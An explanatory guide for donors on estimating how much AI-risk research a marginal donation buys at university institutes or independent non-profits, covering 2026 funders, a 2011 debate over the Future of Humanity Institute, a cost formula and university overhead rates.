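# Funding AI-risk research at university institutes or at independent non-profits: how to estimate what a donation buys

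## University institutes, independent non-profits and the money that reaches them

AI-risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Its best-known branch is alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as asking how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Other branches test models for dangerous abilities, forecast how fast the technology will move, or work on law and policy. Researchers do this work in AI companies, government bodies, universities and charities. A donor who wants more of it usually must choose between a university and a charity. The choice affects how much extra research the money leads to. Donors were already debating this in 2011 over Oxford's Future of Humanity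 Institute and a small American charity, the Singularity Institute.

Philanthropy pays for much of the AI-risk research outside AI companies, mostly because few others have a strong reason to. A company profits when its own models behave reliably, and the big developers employ safety teams for that purpose. But a general method for keeping AI under control is free to use once published, so it has no paying customers. Research that might embarrass a developer has even fewer commercial backers.

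Developers fund some outside work. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, defended one such contribution in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Governments also provide money. In October 2026, Britain announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though the institute also has to pay its own technical staff and do its own model testing.

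### Who employs the researchers and who holds the money

A university institute is a research centre that is legally part of a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded one at Oxford in 2005, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was initially set up for three years but lasted until 2024. Oxford legally employed FHI's researchers. Donations went into the university's accounts, and the university used them to pay FHI's salaries and bills. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, so Bostrom could choose a candidate but needed the university's agreement to appoint one. In 2020, the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, according to FHI's website.

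FHI had much more control over its research agenda. Bostrom wanted to shield the staff from ordinary academic pressures, and they published on pandemics, embryo selection and the search for extraterrestrial life as well as on AI safety and governance.

An independent non-profit is a charity with its own board and accounts whose main purpose is AI-risk research. The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, had this form. It employed its researchers directly and could spend its money on anything within its charitable purpose. Its managers answered to a board, could hire whomever the budget allowed, and set the research agenda with its donors in mind. A charity like this has no parent institution that can refuse a hire or cover a deficit.

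Both university institutes and independent non-profits still do AI-risk research. Redwood Research, a non-profit lab, works on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system whose verifying component is designed to have as little drive to act on the world as possible. On the university side, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, set up much like the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

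Much university research happens outside dedicated institutes. At Stanford, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work as ordinary faculty members on making the training of AI models more predictable. A donor's legal position is nearly the same as with an institute, since the university employs the staff and holds the money. Universities also have offices that deal with large funders on their professors' behalf. At a seminar in March 2026, Ohio State's senior director of foundation engagement took professors through the open calls of two American funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026).

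### Gifts, grants and contracts

An organisation may spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its purpose, including rent. A donor may instead earmark a gift for a named person, post, project or subject. Joel Becker made a very small earmarked grant in October 2023 through Manifund, a platform that gives individuals money to hand out. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of the philosopher Rob Long's time, so that Long could research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs.

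Researchers normally apply for a grant with a written proposal. The funder compares proposals and picks some, and the researchers agree to do roughly what they proposed. Under a contract, the funder orders a specific piece of work, such as an evaluation of a model, and receives a report or a dataset. Tied funding means any grant or contract that requires researchers to produce work the funder has specified.

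A single grant can leave its recipient a fair amount of freedom and still attach conditions to part of the money. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, has $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for funding researchers elsewhere.

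### The average and the margin

Whatever form the money takes, a donor wants to know what a marginal donation will do, meaning money on top of what the organisation would otherwise receive. Its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of the organisation's funding.

Suppose an institute spends $2 million a year and gets eight researcher-years of work, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year. The average cost is $250,000 per researcher-year, which includes the rent, the director and the bookkeeper that the institute already pays for. A ninth researcher might add only $150,000 a year, so a further $300,000 would buy two researcher-years, whereas dividing it by the average cost gives 1.2. If the university has frozen hiring, the same $300,000 buys no new researcher this year. The average cost is $250,000 in both cases, and it is usually the only figure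 an outsider can work out from published accounts.

### The funding scene in 2026

The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

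The table compares Coefficient's own figures with figures for some other funders from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The bulletin's numbers are often best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | AI-safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
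| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Some figures in the 2026 column are uncertain. The Longview figure, for example, is double the amount of money the organisation appeared to have moved by June. The overall direction is still clear.

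The biggest AI grants that Coefficient singles out went to organisations outside universities. Its largest AI-safety grant ever was $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, but on a far smaller scale.

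The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of governments, foundations and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, has paid for research at both universities and independent non-profits. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen. The recipients include LawZero, Silverstein and Ganguli at Stanford, and a team under the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

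Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, which would be a large grant for most professors. The whole fund is only about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but a similar programme that year is now unlikely, according to the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute does expect to run further academic grant programmes, which may suit university groups better than charities.

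### Money from the share listings

Much larger sums may come from the AI companies' own shareholders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has not listed, and by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved the date to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the listing was expected in the first half of that year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

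Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives the most careful account of what Anthropic's listing could bring. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion more, both at $95 a share. All three together were worth about $156 billion at the 23 November close and $144 billion a few days later, after the shares fell. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's prospectus describes those promises as voluntary and revocable.

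Hardly any of this money can reach a research group yet. Most employees face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and the founders face one of up to a year. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Shares that employees put in donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts later) may stay there indefinitely, because the law requires no annual payout.

No one has said what portion of the money will go to AI risk. Anthropic's commitments this year include $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits.

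The annual estimates need the same caution. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated about $40 billion. Both figures cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and Berger's assumed that both AI companies would go public. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would also come to depend on those companies' share prices.

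Coefficient is already spending in anticipation. It argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

### Small donors and large ones

A donor with $10,000 may still find useful grants to make in a field where one funder commits over $1 billion in a year. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each grantmaker knows a limited number of people and places. Coefficient names its own staff's time as the main limit on its impact, which gives this argument some support.

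Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four of the platform's grantmakers in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that this stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. The multiple deserves little weight because Manifund chose the example with hindsight, while raising money, and because the size of a later grant reflects funders' opinion of a group rather than directly measuring its research. But the case shows that a modest sum can help start an organisation if it arrives early enough.

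The choice between a university and an independent non-profit affects whether a small donation can do anything by itself. An independent non-profit can put $10,000 towards a few weeks of someone's time, but a university may have to hold that sum until it has enough money for a post and someone has approved the post.

Large donors have nearly the reverse problem, because a gift of tens of millions of dollars requires the recipient to find researchers, managers and computers faster than it has ever tried to. Coefficient itself reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If researchers are scarcer than money, part of a large gift is spent hiring them away from other groups. The gift's value then depends heavily on how quickly the recipient is allowed to hire, what it is allowed to pay, and whether the posts survive once the donor stops giving.

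## The quantity to estimate: how much relevant research a marginal donation causes

In 2011, donors comparing FHI with the Singularity Institute could easily count papers, press appearances and website visitors, but they needed to estimate how much extra AI-risk research one more gift would cause. FHI's director answered a direct question about this that year on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that both organisations sponsored. He was much more optimistic than the person asking, partly because they were estimating different things.

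### The exchange on LessWrong

The discussion took place in the comments on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post about a far more ambitious estimate. Participants at a rationality workshop had sketched a model of how many lives a dollar could save. They assumed that the risk from AI was 10%, that 100 good papers would persuade a further 30% of AI researchers to take safety seriously, and that each paper would cost $100,000, the full cost of a graduate student for a year. On those numbers, each dollar reduces the risk by three in a billion. The post converts this to a little over two lives, but for a population of 7 billion the correct figure is 21. Commenters raised larger objections, including that a researcher who takes safety seriously may still not know how to build a safe system, and that a careless rival may finish first.

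A sceptical reader offered the Singularity Institute $10 for every peer-reviewed paper it produced on AI safety, or $20 for a technical one, and doubted having to pay anything in the next 50 years. Carl Shulman, who was a research associate at FHI by 2013, replied that some papers were on the way and that FHI also used funding to produce papers on these subjects. FHI estimated that employing a postdoc (a researcher on a fixed-term post after a doctorate) for two years cost about $200,000, including travel, conferences, journal fees and a share of overhead and administration.

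A commenter asked whether this was true of marginal funds. Shulman said it was, because a shortage of money limited the number of posts. He warned that new hires would on average be less productive than Bostrom, since it is hard to get academics to leave the agenda they arrive with, and he advised averaging over the last several hires. Apparently the same commenter was still unconvinced, replying that only Bostrom and Anders Sandberg seemed to be researching AI risk, plus perhaps the economist Robin Hanson, if he counted as working at FHI. The commenter thought some marginal money would fund AI-risk research, but surely "a lot less than half".

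Bostrom then blamed much of the spread of topics on a lack of unrestricted funds and of guarantees about future funding. FHI had to seek academic grants, which required it to do some less relevant work. He thought it would be unfortunate if private donors held that work against the institute.

The commenter accepted the point and asked more precisely what fraction of marginal, unearmarked dollars given to FHI would cause a dollar's worth of research that someone with the Singularity Institute's typical expectations about the future would consider highly relevant. Bostrom answered, "A high fraction." He added that a dollar's worth of research is not well defined, because so much depends on who receives the dollar, and that FHI's topics would also depend on whom it could recruit. The commenter explained that the yardstick was Shulman's $200,000 postdoc.

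Shulman guessed that FHI got one researcher equivalent to Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord for every two or three people it hired. Some of the other hires had done essentially no work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation's prospects. He also pointed out that a donor could earmark money for a post on machine intelligence and follow that person's output. When the commenter supposed that this would take a very large sum, Shulman replied that it would take $200,000, which a donor could save up alone or with others.

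In September 2011, Kaj_Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* attributed both quoted replies to Bostrom and the cost and hiring estimates to Shulman.

### The record and the forecast

The commenter's "a lot less than half" and Bostrom's "a high fraction" can both be right. The commenter was describing FHI's existing staff and their work, which reflected years of tied funding. Bostrom was predicting how he would use new, unrestricted money. If, for example, 30% of FHI's research time had gone to AI risk under tied funding, but 80% of the time bought with unrestricted gifts would, the relevant figure for a donor considering an unrestricted gift would be 80%.

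Whether the donor should believe a figure like 80% depends on why the earlier work ranged so widely. Unrestricted money removes the cause if it was funders' conditions, but pays for more of the same if researchers were following their own interests. Bostrom emphasised the conditions and Shulman the interests, though each accepted that the other explanation played some part. Bostrom said that recruitment limited what FHI could study, and Shulman said two years later that grants often pulled FHI's work towards funders' interests, according to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). So some improvement over the record was likely, though probably less than Bostrom's phrase suggests. He was talking to a possible donor and never gave a number.

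The commenter's estimate has a different weakness, because a list of names does not show where the money goes. In the September discussion, another reader worried that several of FHI's research associates had little interest in existential risk. Kaj_Sotala replied that FHI's annual report described research associates as unsalaried. Shulman agreed, and noted that Hanson's salary came from George Mason University. An unpaid associate who writes about theoretical physics costs a donor almost nothing. For about half of the two years that *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* covers, FHI's only research staff were Bostrom and Sandberg, the two people the commenter had credited with work on AI risk. Both also wrote about other things, so the relevant share of their time was below 100%, but it may still have been well above what a reader would guess from the names on the website.

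### A formula

It helps to estimate each of these things separately and then multiply:

**Relevant researcher-years = D/(1 + h) × s × (1 − d(1 − v)) × r × q / c**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | the size of the gift |
| h | the overhead rate, as a fraction of direct costs |
| s | the share of the money that the organisation can spend |
| d | the share of the gift that displaces other money |
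| v | the value of a displaced dollar, relative to a dollar spent here |
| r | the relevance share of the research time |
| q | a weight for the quality of the researcher |
| c | the direct cost of one researcher-year |

The first step is to remove overhead from the donation. Organisations usually charge it as a percentage of direct costs, so a donor has to divide the gift by 1 + h, where h is the overhead rate, rather than multiply it by 1 − h. At a rate of 25%, a gift of $100,000 covers $80,000 of direct costs and $20,000 of overhead.

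The next factor, s, is the share of the remaining money that the organisation can turn into work within the period the donor cares about. FHI planned to put £1 million of a 2017 grant into its reserves, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Reserves can make it safer to offer long contracts, but money held in reserve pays for no research that year. A donor who thinks research in three years will be worth half as much as research now can count a pound held until then as half a pound.

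Suppose 40% of a gift displaces a grant that the institute would otherwise have received. If the other funder spends that money on something half as valuable to the donor, v is 0.5 and the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If the other funder gives it to an equally good AI-risk group, v is 1 and the donor loses nothing. If it goes to malaria nets, v is 0 for a donor who counts only AI-risk research. The formula therefore estimates the relevant research that the gift causes at any organisation, not just at the institute.

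The remaining money buys researcher-years at a cost of c each. Multiplying by r counts only the time spent on questions the donor considers important. Multiplying by q adjusts for how good the researcher is compared with a reference person, who has a weight of 1.

Donors can easily count overhead twice. Shulman's $200,000 already included a share of overhead and administration, so h should be zero when his figure is used for c. Applying a 25% rate as well would wrongly cut the estimate for a $200,000 gift from 2 researcher-years to 1.6. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) reports a later FHI figure of about £77,000 per researcher-year, given by the manager who ran much of FHI's daily business. That sum includes office rent and a fraction of administrators' and supervisors' time, so adding overhead to it would risk the same error.

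Because the factors multiply, several modest losses combine into a large one. Suppose a donor gives $300,000, a researcher-year has a direct cost of $100,000, and overhead, unspent money, displacement, relevance and quality each reduce the remaining amount by 20%. The formula then gives 0.98 researcher-years, compared with the three the donor might have expected.

The formula stops at researcher-years, whereas the workshop's model tried to continue to lives saved. One commenter on that model concluded that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An estimate of researcher-years could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but a donor can check most of its parts by asking the organisation or reading its accounts. A donor choosing between two groups that study the same problem also doesn't need to know how much a year of research reduces the risk, because the reduction is roughly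 the same for both.

### Shulman's figures

Two years for $200,000 is $100,000 per researcher-year. If h is zero and there is no unspent money or displacement, only r and q remain to be estimated. Shulman's guess of one Sandberg or Ord equivalent per two or three hires covers both, because a hire must do relevant work of a certain standard to count as a hit. The simplest approach is to set q = 1 for work of that standard and r to one-half or one-third. A relevant researcher-year then costs $200,000 if every second hire is a hit and $300,000 if every third one is. A $200,000 gift therefore pays for two researcher-years but yields only one relevant year, or two-thirds of one.

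These numbers are calculated as if the misses did nothing useful and the hits worked only on relevant questions, and neither is quite true. If each miss spends a fifth of the time on something useful, the cost falls to about $167,000 with two hires per hit and $214,000 with three. But the hits had other interests too. A Singularity Institute staff member, commenting on *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), thought that Sandberg worked on existential risk less often than Bostrom or Stuart Armstrong did. If a hit spends 60% of the time on relevant questions and a miss spends none, the cost is about $333,000 with two hires per hit and $500,000 with three.

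The hit rate is based on very few people. When Shulman repeated the $200,000 figure in September 2011, he gave no hit rate, but he named four past hires and described them as "some hits and some misses". Two hits in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Shulman knew more about these people than a count conveys, so his guess deserves more confidence than that interval suggests, but a donor should not give much weight to the difference between one in two and one in three. FHI was also changing quickly, so a rate based on its first few hires may not hold for the next few. Its full-time research team had grown to seven by November 2012, its largest size yet, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

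### Researchers who leave and researchers who stay

Shulman added that good researchers accumulate because the others are more likely to leave. This can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the good researcher stays for six years, each of the others leaves after two, and everyone costs $100,000 a year.

| | Two hires per hit | Three hires per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant years out of all years paid for | 6 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
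| Relevance share | 75% | 60% |
| Cost per relevant year, first two years only | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost per relevant year, whole period | $133,000 | $167,000 |

The lower costs in the last row describe the whole stream of spending, but a single gift of $200,000 pays only for one person's first two years, when nobody yet knows whether the hire is a hit. Someone else has to pay for years three to six, and that donor gets more for their money, because extending the contract of a known hit costs $100,000 per relevant researcher-year with no misses to pay for. The first donor can reasonably claim some credit for having found the person, but the two donors cannot both claim all of it.

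Extensions like this were available at FHI in 2014, when it told Beckstead that some strong researchers would soon run out of institutional funding and listed keeping them as one use for a gift of around £600,000. A donor should check how likely such a researcher is to get a new grant. If the researcher would probably have received one anyway, r is close to 1 but d is also high, so the donation buys much less than it appears to.

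Short contracts help an institute part with people who turn out to have other interests. For example, one FHI postdoc who worked mainly on the philosophy of mind left for an ordinary philosophy job. But attrition can also work against the donor, because strong researchers get the most offers from elsewhere and may not wait while an institute looks for its next grant. FHI had recently run down its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. If hires who do relevant research leave after two years and the others stay for six, the relevance share falls to 25% when one hire in two does relevant research, and to 14% when one in three does.

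### Whom the money hires

Bostrom's reply mentioned that a recruiting institute can take either a weaker researcher with a long record in the field or a slightly stronger one who may drift into irrelevant work. In the formula this is a trade between r and q. If the experienced candidate has a relevance share of 0.9 and a quality weight of 0.7, the product is 0.63. A stronger candidate with a relevance share of 0.5 and a quality weight of 1.2 comes to 0.60, nearly the same. So an institute that hires some people who do irrelevant work may be taking reasonable gambles on talent rather than hiring badly.

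The other choice is between someone who already contributes to the field and someone new to it. The experienced person is a safer choice but might have done much the same research in another job. The formula does not account for this properly, because d covers displaced money and not displaced people, so a donor has to correct for it separately. If a recruit would have done 80% of the same relevant work elsewhere, only 20% of each relevant year is extra.

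Around late 2012, FHI advertised a post and found four highly qualified applicants, but could afford only one. It hired one of the others a year later, and another valuable project hired a second within a couple of months. More funding would have paid for a year of the first person's research at FHI, but would mostly have moved the second from one useful job to another. FHI's manager said that more funding would have produced "an additional few years of valuable research", which is true of research done at FHI, but the gain to the field would probably have been smaller.

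A gift can also cause research by funding support staff instead of a researcher. The same manager thought that FHI had too few support staff and that more would increase everyone's output, including Bostrom's. Here c is the cost of the support divided by the research time it frees. An assistant who costs £30,000 a year and saves each of five researchers a tenth of their time frees half a researcher-year, so c is £60,000 per researcher-year. The donor knows in advance whose time the gift will free, so they have to guess much less about r and q than with a new postdoc.

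### Who decides what is relevant

The question to Bostrom defined relevance from the viewpoint of someone with the Singularity Institute's typical expectations about the future. It had to specify a viewpoint because relevance depends on the donor's beliefs. Someone who expects powerful AI within decades and thinks it could kill everyone will classify FHI's work differently from someone who worries mainly about pandemics.

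Even donors who share the same worry can disagree about how much credit a particular paper deserves. Shulman gave the example of "Probing the Improbable", by Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, which is about how far to trust very low estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. A donor who wants research on AI specifically might give it no credit, while one who thinks the whole field needs better ways of estimating extreme risks might give it full credit. Similarly, FHI's 2008 report on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) matters to AI risk if emulation is a likely and more controllable route to advanced AI, but hardly at all otherwise.

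These disagreements greatly affect the result. A researcher might cost $100,000 a year and spend 30% of their time on AI, 30% on methods for studying catastrophes in general and 40% on human enhancement. A relevant researcher-year then costs $333,000 if only the AI work counts, or $167,000 if the work on methods counts too. Few differences in overhead would change the figure as much. The donor should therefore write down a definition before looking at anyone's publications and apply it to every organisation, to avoid stretching it for a group they already like.

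The estimate needs to measure time spent on relevant research, and publication lists are a poor guide to that. According to *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, the 22 journal articles FHI highlighted from those years had 59 citations between them, and 39 of those were to a single article on cognitive enhancement. Weighting by citations would therefore suggest that FHI mainly studied cognitive enhancement. Authorship is misleading too, because a colleague with no relevant papers might still have contributed relevant work. Shulman pointed out that other FHI staff had helped with many of Bostrom's and Sandberg's publications and with events such as the Winter Intelligence Conference. The best source is probably the researchers themselves, if they will say roughly how they spent the past year.

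Bostrom thought that the research he would do with unrestricted money would coincide "pretty well" with what the specified judge would prefer. He set the institute's agenda, so he was well placed to predict its topics. The donor had to decide whether those topics were the right ones.

An independent non-profit can also have a relevance share below 1, even if its charter covers only AI risk. Between 2008 and 2010 the Singularity Institute provided the initial funding for OpenCog, a project to build general AI, and the institute's director of research organised conferences on building general AI. A donor worried about AI risk could consider this work irrelevant or even harmful. The institute had dropped it by September 2011. The institute also put a lot of effort into essays on how to reason well. Some donors valued these for drawing people into the field, while others would not have counted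 them as research.

A relevant topic does not guarantee a finished paper either. A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* asked what had become of the papers the Singularity Institute had proposed in a 2010 fundraising challenge. Versions of many had appeared, but after long delays, because the organisers had underestimated how hard it was to get skilled people to make progress. An outside author had taken on a paper about AI-risk philanthropy and never delivered it. Donors had paid specifically for only two papers, and most of the challenge money had gone into general funds.

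### Research that other people pay for

Bostrom also said that the fraction might be larger than one. Talks, conferences and other influence can bring outside researchers into the field, and somebody else pays their salaries. A donor can allow for this by multiplying the result by 1 + e, where e is the number of relevant researcher-years that each relevant researcher-year at the organisation causes elsewhere. If the quality weight is 1 and r is 0.75, a dollar spent on research causes more than a dollar's worth of relevant research when e is above one-third. If r is one-third, e must be above 2.

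Some evidence suggests that FHI's influence was substantial. Its manager told Beckstead in 2014 that its efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had got Stuart Russell and others actively involved, and that the interest it had created in existential risk had led to two similar centres, at Cambridge and MIT. Even a small part of the credit for Russell's later centre at Berkeley would be worth many postdoc-years. But this is FHI's own account, given to an interviewer who also worked there, and Russell might have taken up the subject anyway.

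Most of that influence also came from established figures. A donor paying for one more postdoc should assume a much lower e than FHI's history suggests, unless the postdoc's job is to organise things for other researchers. An estimate that makes an allowance for FHI's influence should also make one for its rival, the Singularity Institute, which ran an annual Singularity Summit. Shulman said close to a thousand people attended an earlier summit in New York, and the Singularity Institute's supporters credited the event with bringing in academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers.

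A small donor can afford to fund some indirect effects deliberately. FHI had funded a couple of prizes, worth a few thousand pounds each, for students who wrote dissertation abstracts on its subjects, and it found that institutional funders rarely paid for such things. Suppose a prize costs £3,000 and one prize in twenty leads a student to spend a year on the subject instead of something else. Each extra researcher-year would then cost £60,000, a little less than FHI's cost for a year of a researcher's time, including travel and support.

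## What overhead takes from a donation

Overhead is the easiest term in the formula to look up, but published rates can mislead a donor. A university with an official rate of 62% may charge a private foundation only 10%. A charity may quote no rate and still spend a third of its income on rent, accounting and fundraising.

The *Policy on Indirect Costs for Project or Program Grants* (2019) of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, defines a direct cost as one that would not exist without the project, such as a researcher's salary or travel. Indirect costs, such as rent, heating, computer systems, lawyers and accountants, would exist in some amount anyway.

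### Percentages of what?

The overhead rate usually applies to direct costs, so overhead takes a smaller share of the grant than the rate itself. A rate of h takes h/(1 + h) of the total. A 10% rate takes $10 of every $110, or 9.1%, a 60% rate takes $60 of every $160, or 37.5%, and a 100% rate takes half.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, and includes a worked example because applicants often get the calculation wrong. A $110 grant with $10 of overhead meets the limit. A $100 grant with $10 of overhead exceeds it, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. Hewlett normally accepts university overhead of 10% of the total grant, which is 11.1% of direct costs.

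The rate may also apply to only some of the direct costs. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) gives the example of a university grant with $100,000 of direct costs, of which $40,000 goes to another organisation. GiveWell lets the university charge 10% on the $60,000 it spends itself and on the first $25,000 it passes on, so overhead comes to $8,500. Coefficient doesn't let the main recipient charge any overhead on money it passes on. Some funders also exempt equipment and tuition. If half of a project's direct costs are exempt, a 60% rate adds only 30% to the total direct costs, so a group that buys a lot of equipment may pay overhead at well below its university's stated rate.

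### What universities charge

American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, based on what they spend on buildings and administration. MIT, where one of the Alignment Project's grant recipients works, had a rate of 59% for on-campus research in the 2025 fiscal year and 62% in 2026, according to its *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. The provisional rate until June 2027 is also 62%. The University of California, whose Berkeley campus hosts the Center for Human-Compatible AI, averaged about 59% across its campuses, according to its *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025).

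Other funders often pay much less for research in the same buildings. California state agencies have paid the university 40% since July 2026, up from 35%, according to UC Irvine's *State of California Indirect Cost Rate*. Private foundations mostly pay between nothing and 20%, judging by the several dozen policies in Carnegie Mellon's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023). The Keck Foundation paid nothing, the Simons Foundation paid 20% of direct costs, and the MacArthur Foundation paid an unusually high 29%. The rate on a grant therefore depends at least as much on who pays as on what the research costs.

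Foundations get these lower overhead rates partly because they publish them. Universities commonly waive their standard rate for a funder whose written policy applies to every applicant. An individual donor has no such policy and may be charged more just because they didn't ask for a lower rate.

A donor can often avoid the research rate by making a gift. Many American universities take a fee out of gifts, usually a far smaller percentage than the federal rate, and some charge it when the money is spent rather than when it arrives. The fee is normally a share of the whole gift, so a 5% fee on $1 million is $50,000. But if the donor asks for a work plan, deliverables and detailed financial reports, the university may treat the gift as a sponsored project and charge its research rate, which can add a good deal of overhead.

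A laboratory within the university may add its own charge. In *Interdepartmental Laboratory Allocation Rates FY2027*, the federal contracting officer Valarie Woodbury approved a separate rate of 9.9% on salaries and wages at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which would come to $59,400 on $600,000 of salaries. A donor who has negotiated the university's rate down to 10% should check whether a charge like this still applies.

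British universities calculate a full economic cost for each project, which includes buildings, central services and a share of the supervising academics' time. The public research councils normally pay 80% of it. Many charities pay only the direct costs, and the government gives English universities money to cover part of the gap. That support is meant for charity grants won in open competition, so a private gift may not qualify for it, and the university then has to cover the gap itself or ask the donor to. FHI's figure of £77,000 per researcher-year included at least part of the overhead, so its donors paid that part without seeing it as a separate percentage.

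### What $1 million leaves

The table assumes that the rate applies to all direct costs. The 5% gift fee is an illustration.

| Terms | Overhead | Left for direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gift fee of 5% of the total | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, universities: 10% of direct costs | $91,000 | $909,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation, universities: 10% of the total | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, other organisations: 15% of direct costs | $130,000 | $870,000 |
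| Simons Foundation: 20% of direct costs | $167,000 | $833,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation: 29% of direct costs | $225,000 | $775,000 |
| California state agencies: 40% of direct costs | $286,000 | $714,000 |
| University of California average: 59% of direct costs | $371,000 | $629,000 |
| MIT federal rate: 62% of direct costs | $383,000 | $617,000 |

Coefficient describes its 10% overhead limit for universities as non-negotiable, while 15% is what it typically allows everyone else. Hewlett will go above 10% for a university that can show the project costs more, and it sets no fixed limit for American non-profits.

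The difference between the 10% and 62% overhead rates is $292,000, or nearly three researcher-years at a direct cost of $100,000 each, so a donor who would otherwise pay the full rate should negotiate. The difference between 10% and 15% hardly matters, because the higher rate reduces the estimate by only about 4%. Lowering the relevance share from one-half to one-third reduces it by a third.

### The American dispute over a 15% cap

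In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research funder, announced that it would pay no more than 15% for overhead, whatever a university's actual costs. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense soon tried to impose the same cap. On a grant with $1 million of direct costs, a university with a 60% rate would have received $150,000 for overhead instead of $600,000. The administration estimated that the NIH cap would save up to $4 billion a year.

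A federal appeals court ruled unanimously against NIH's cap in January 2026, and judges had by then blocked the other agencies' caps too, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. The administration then let its deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (2026).

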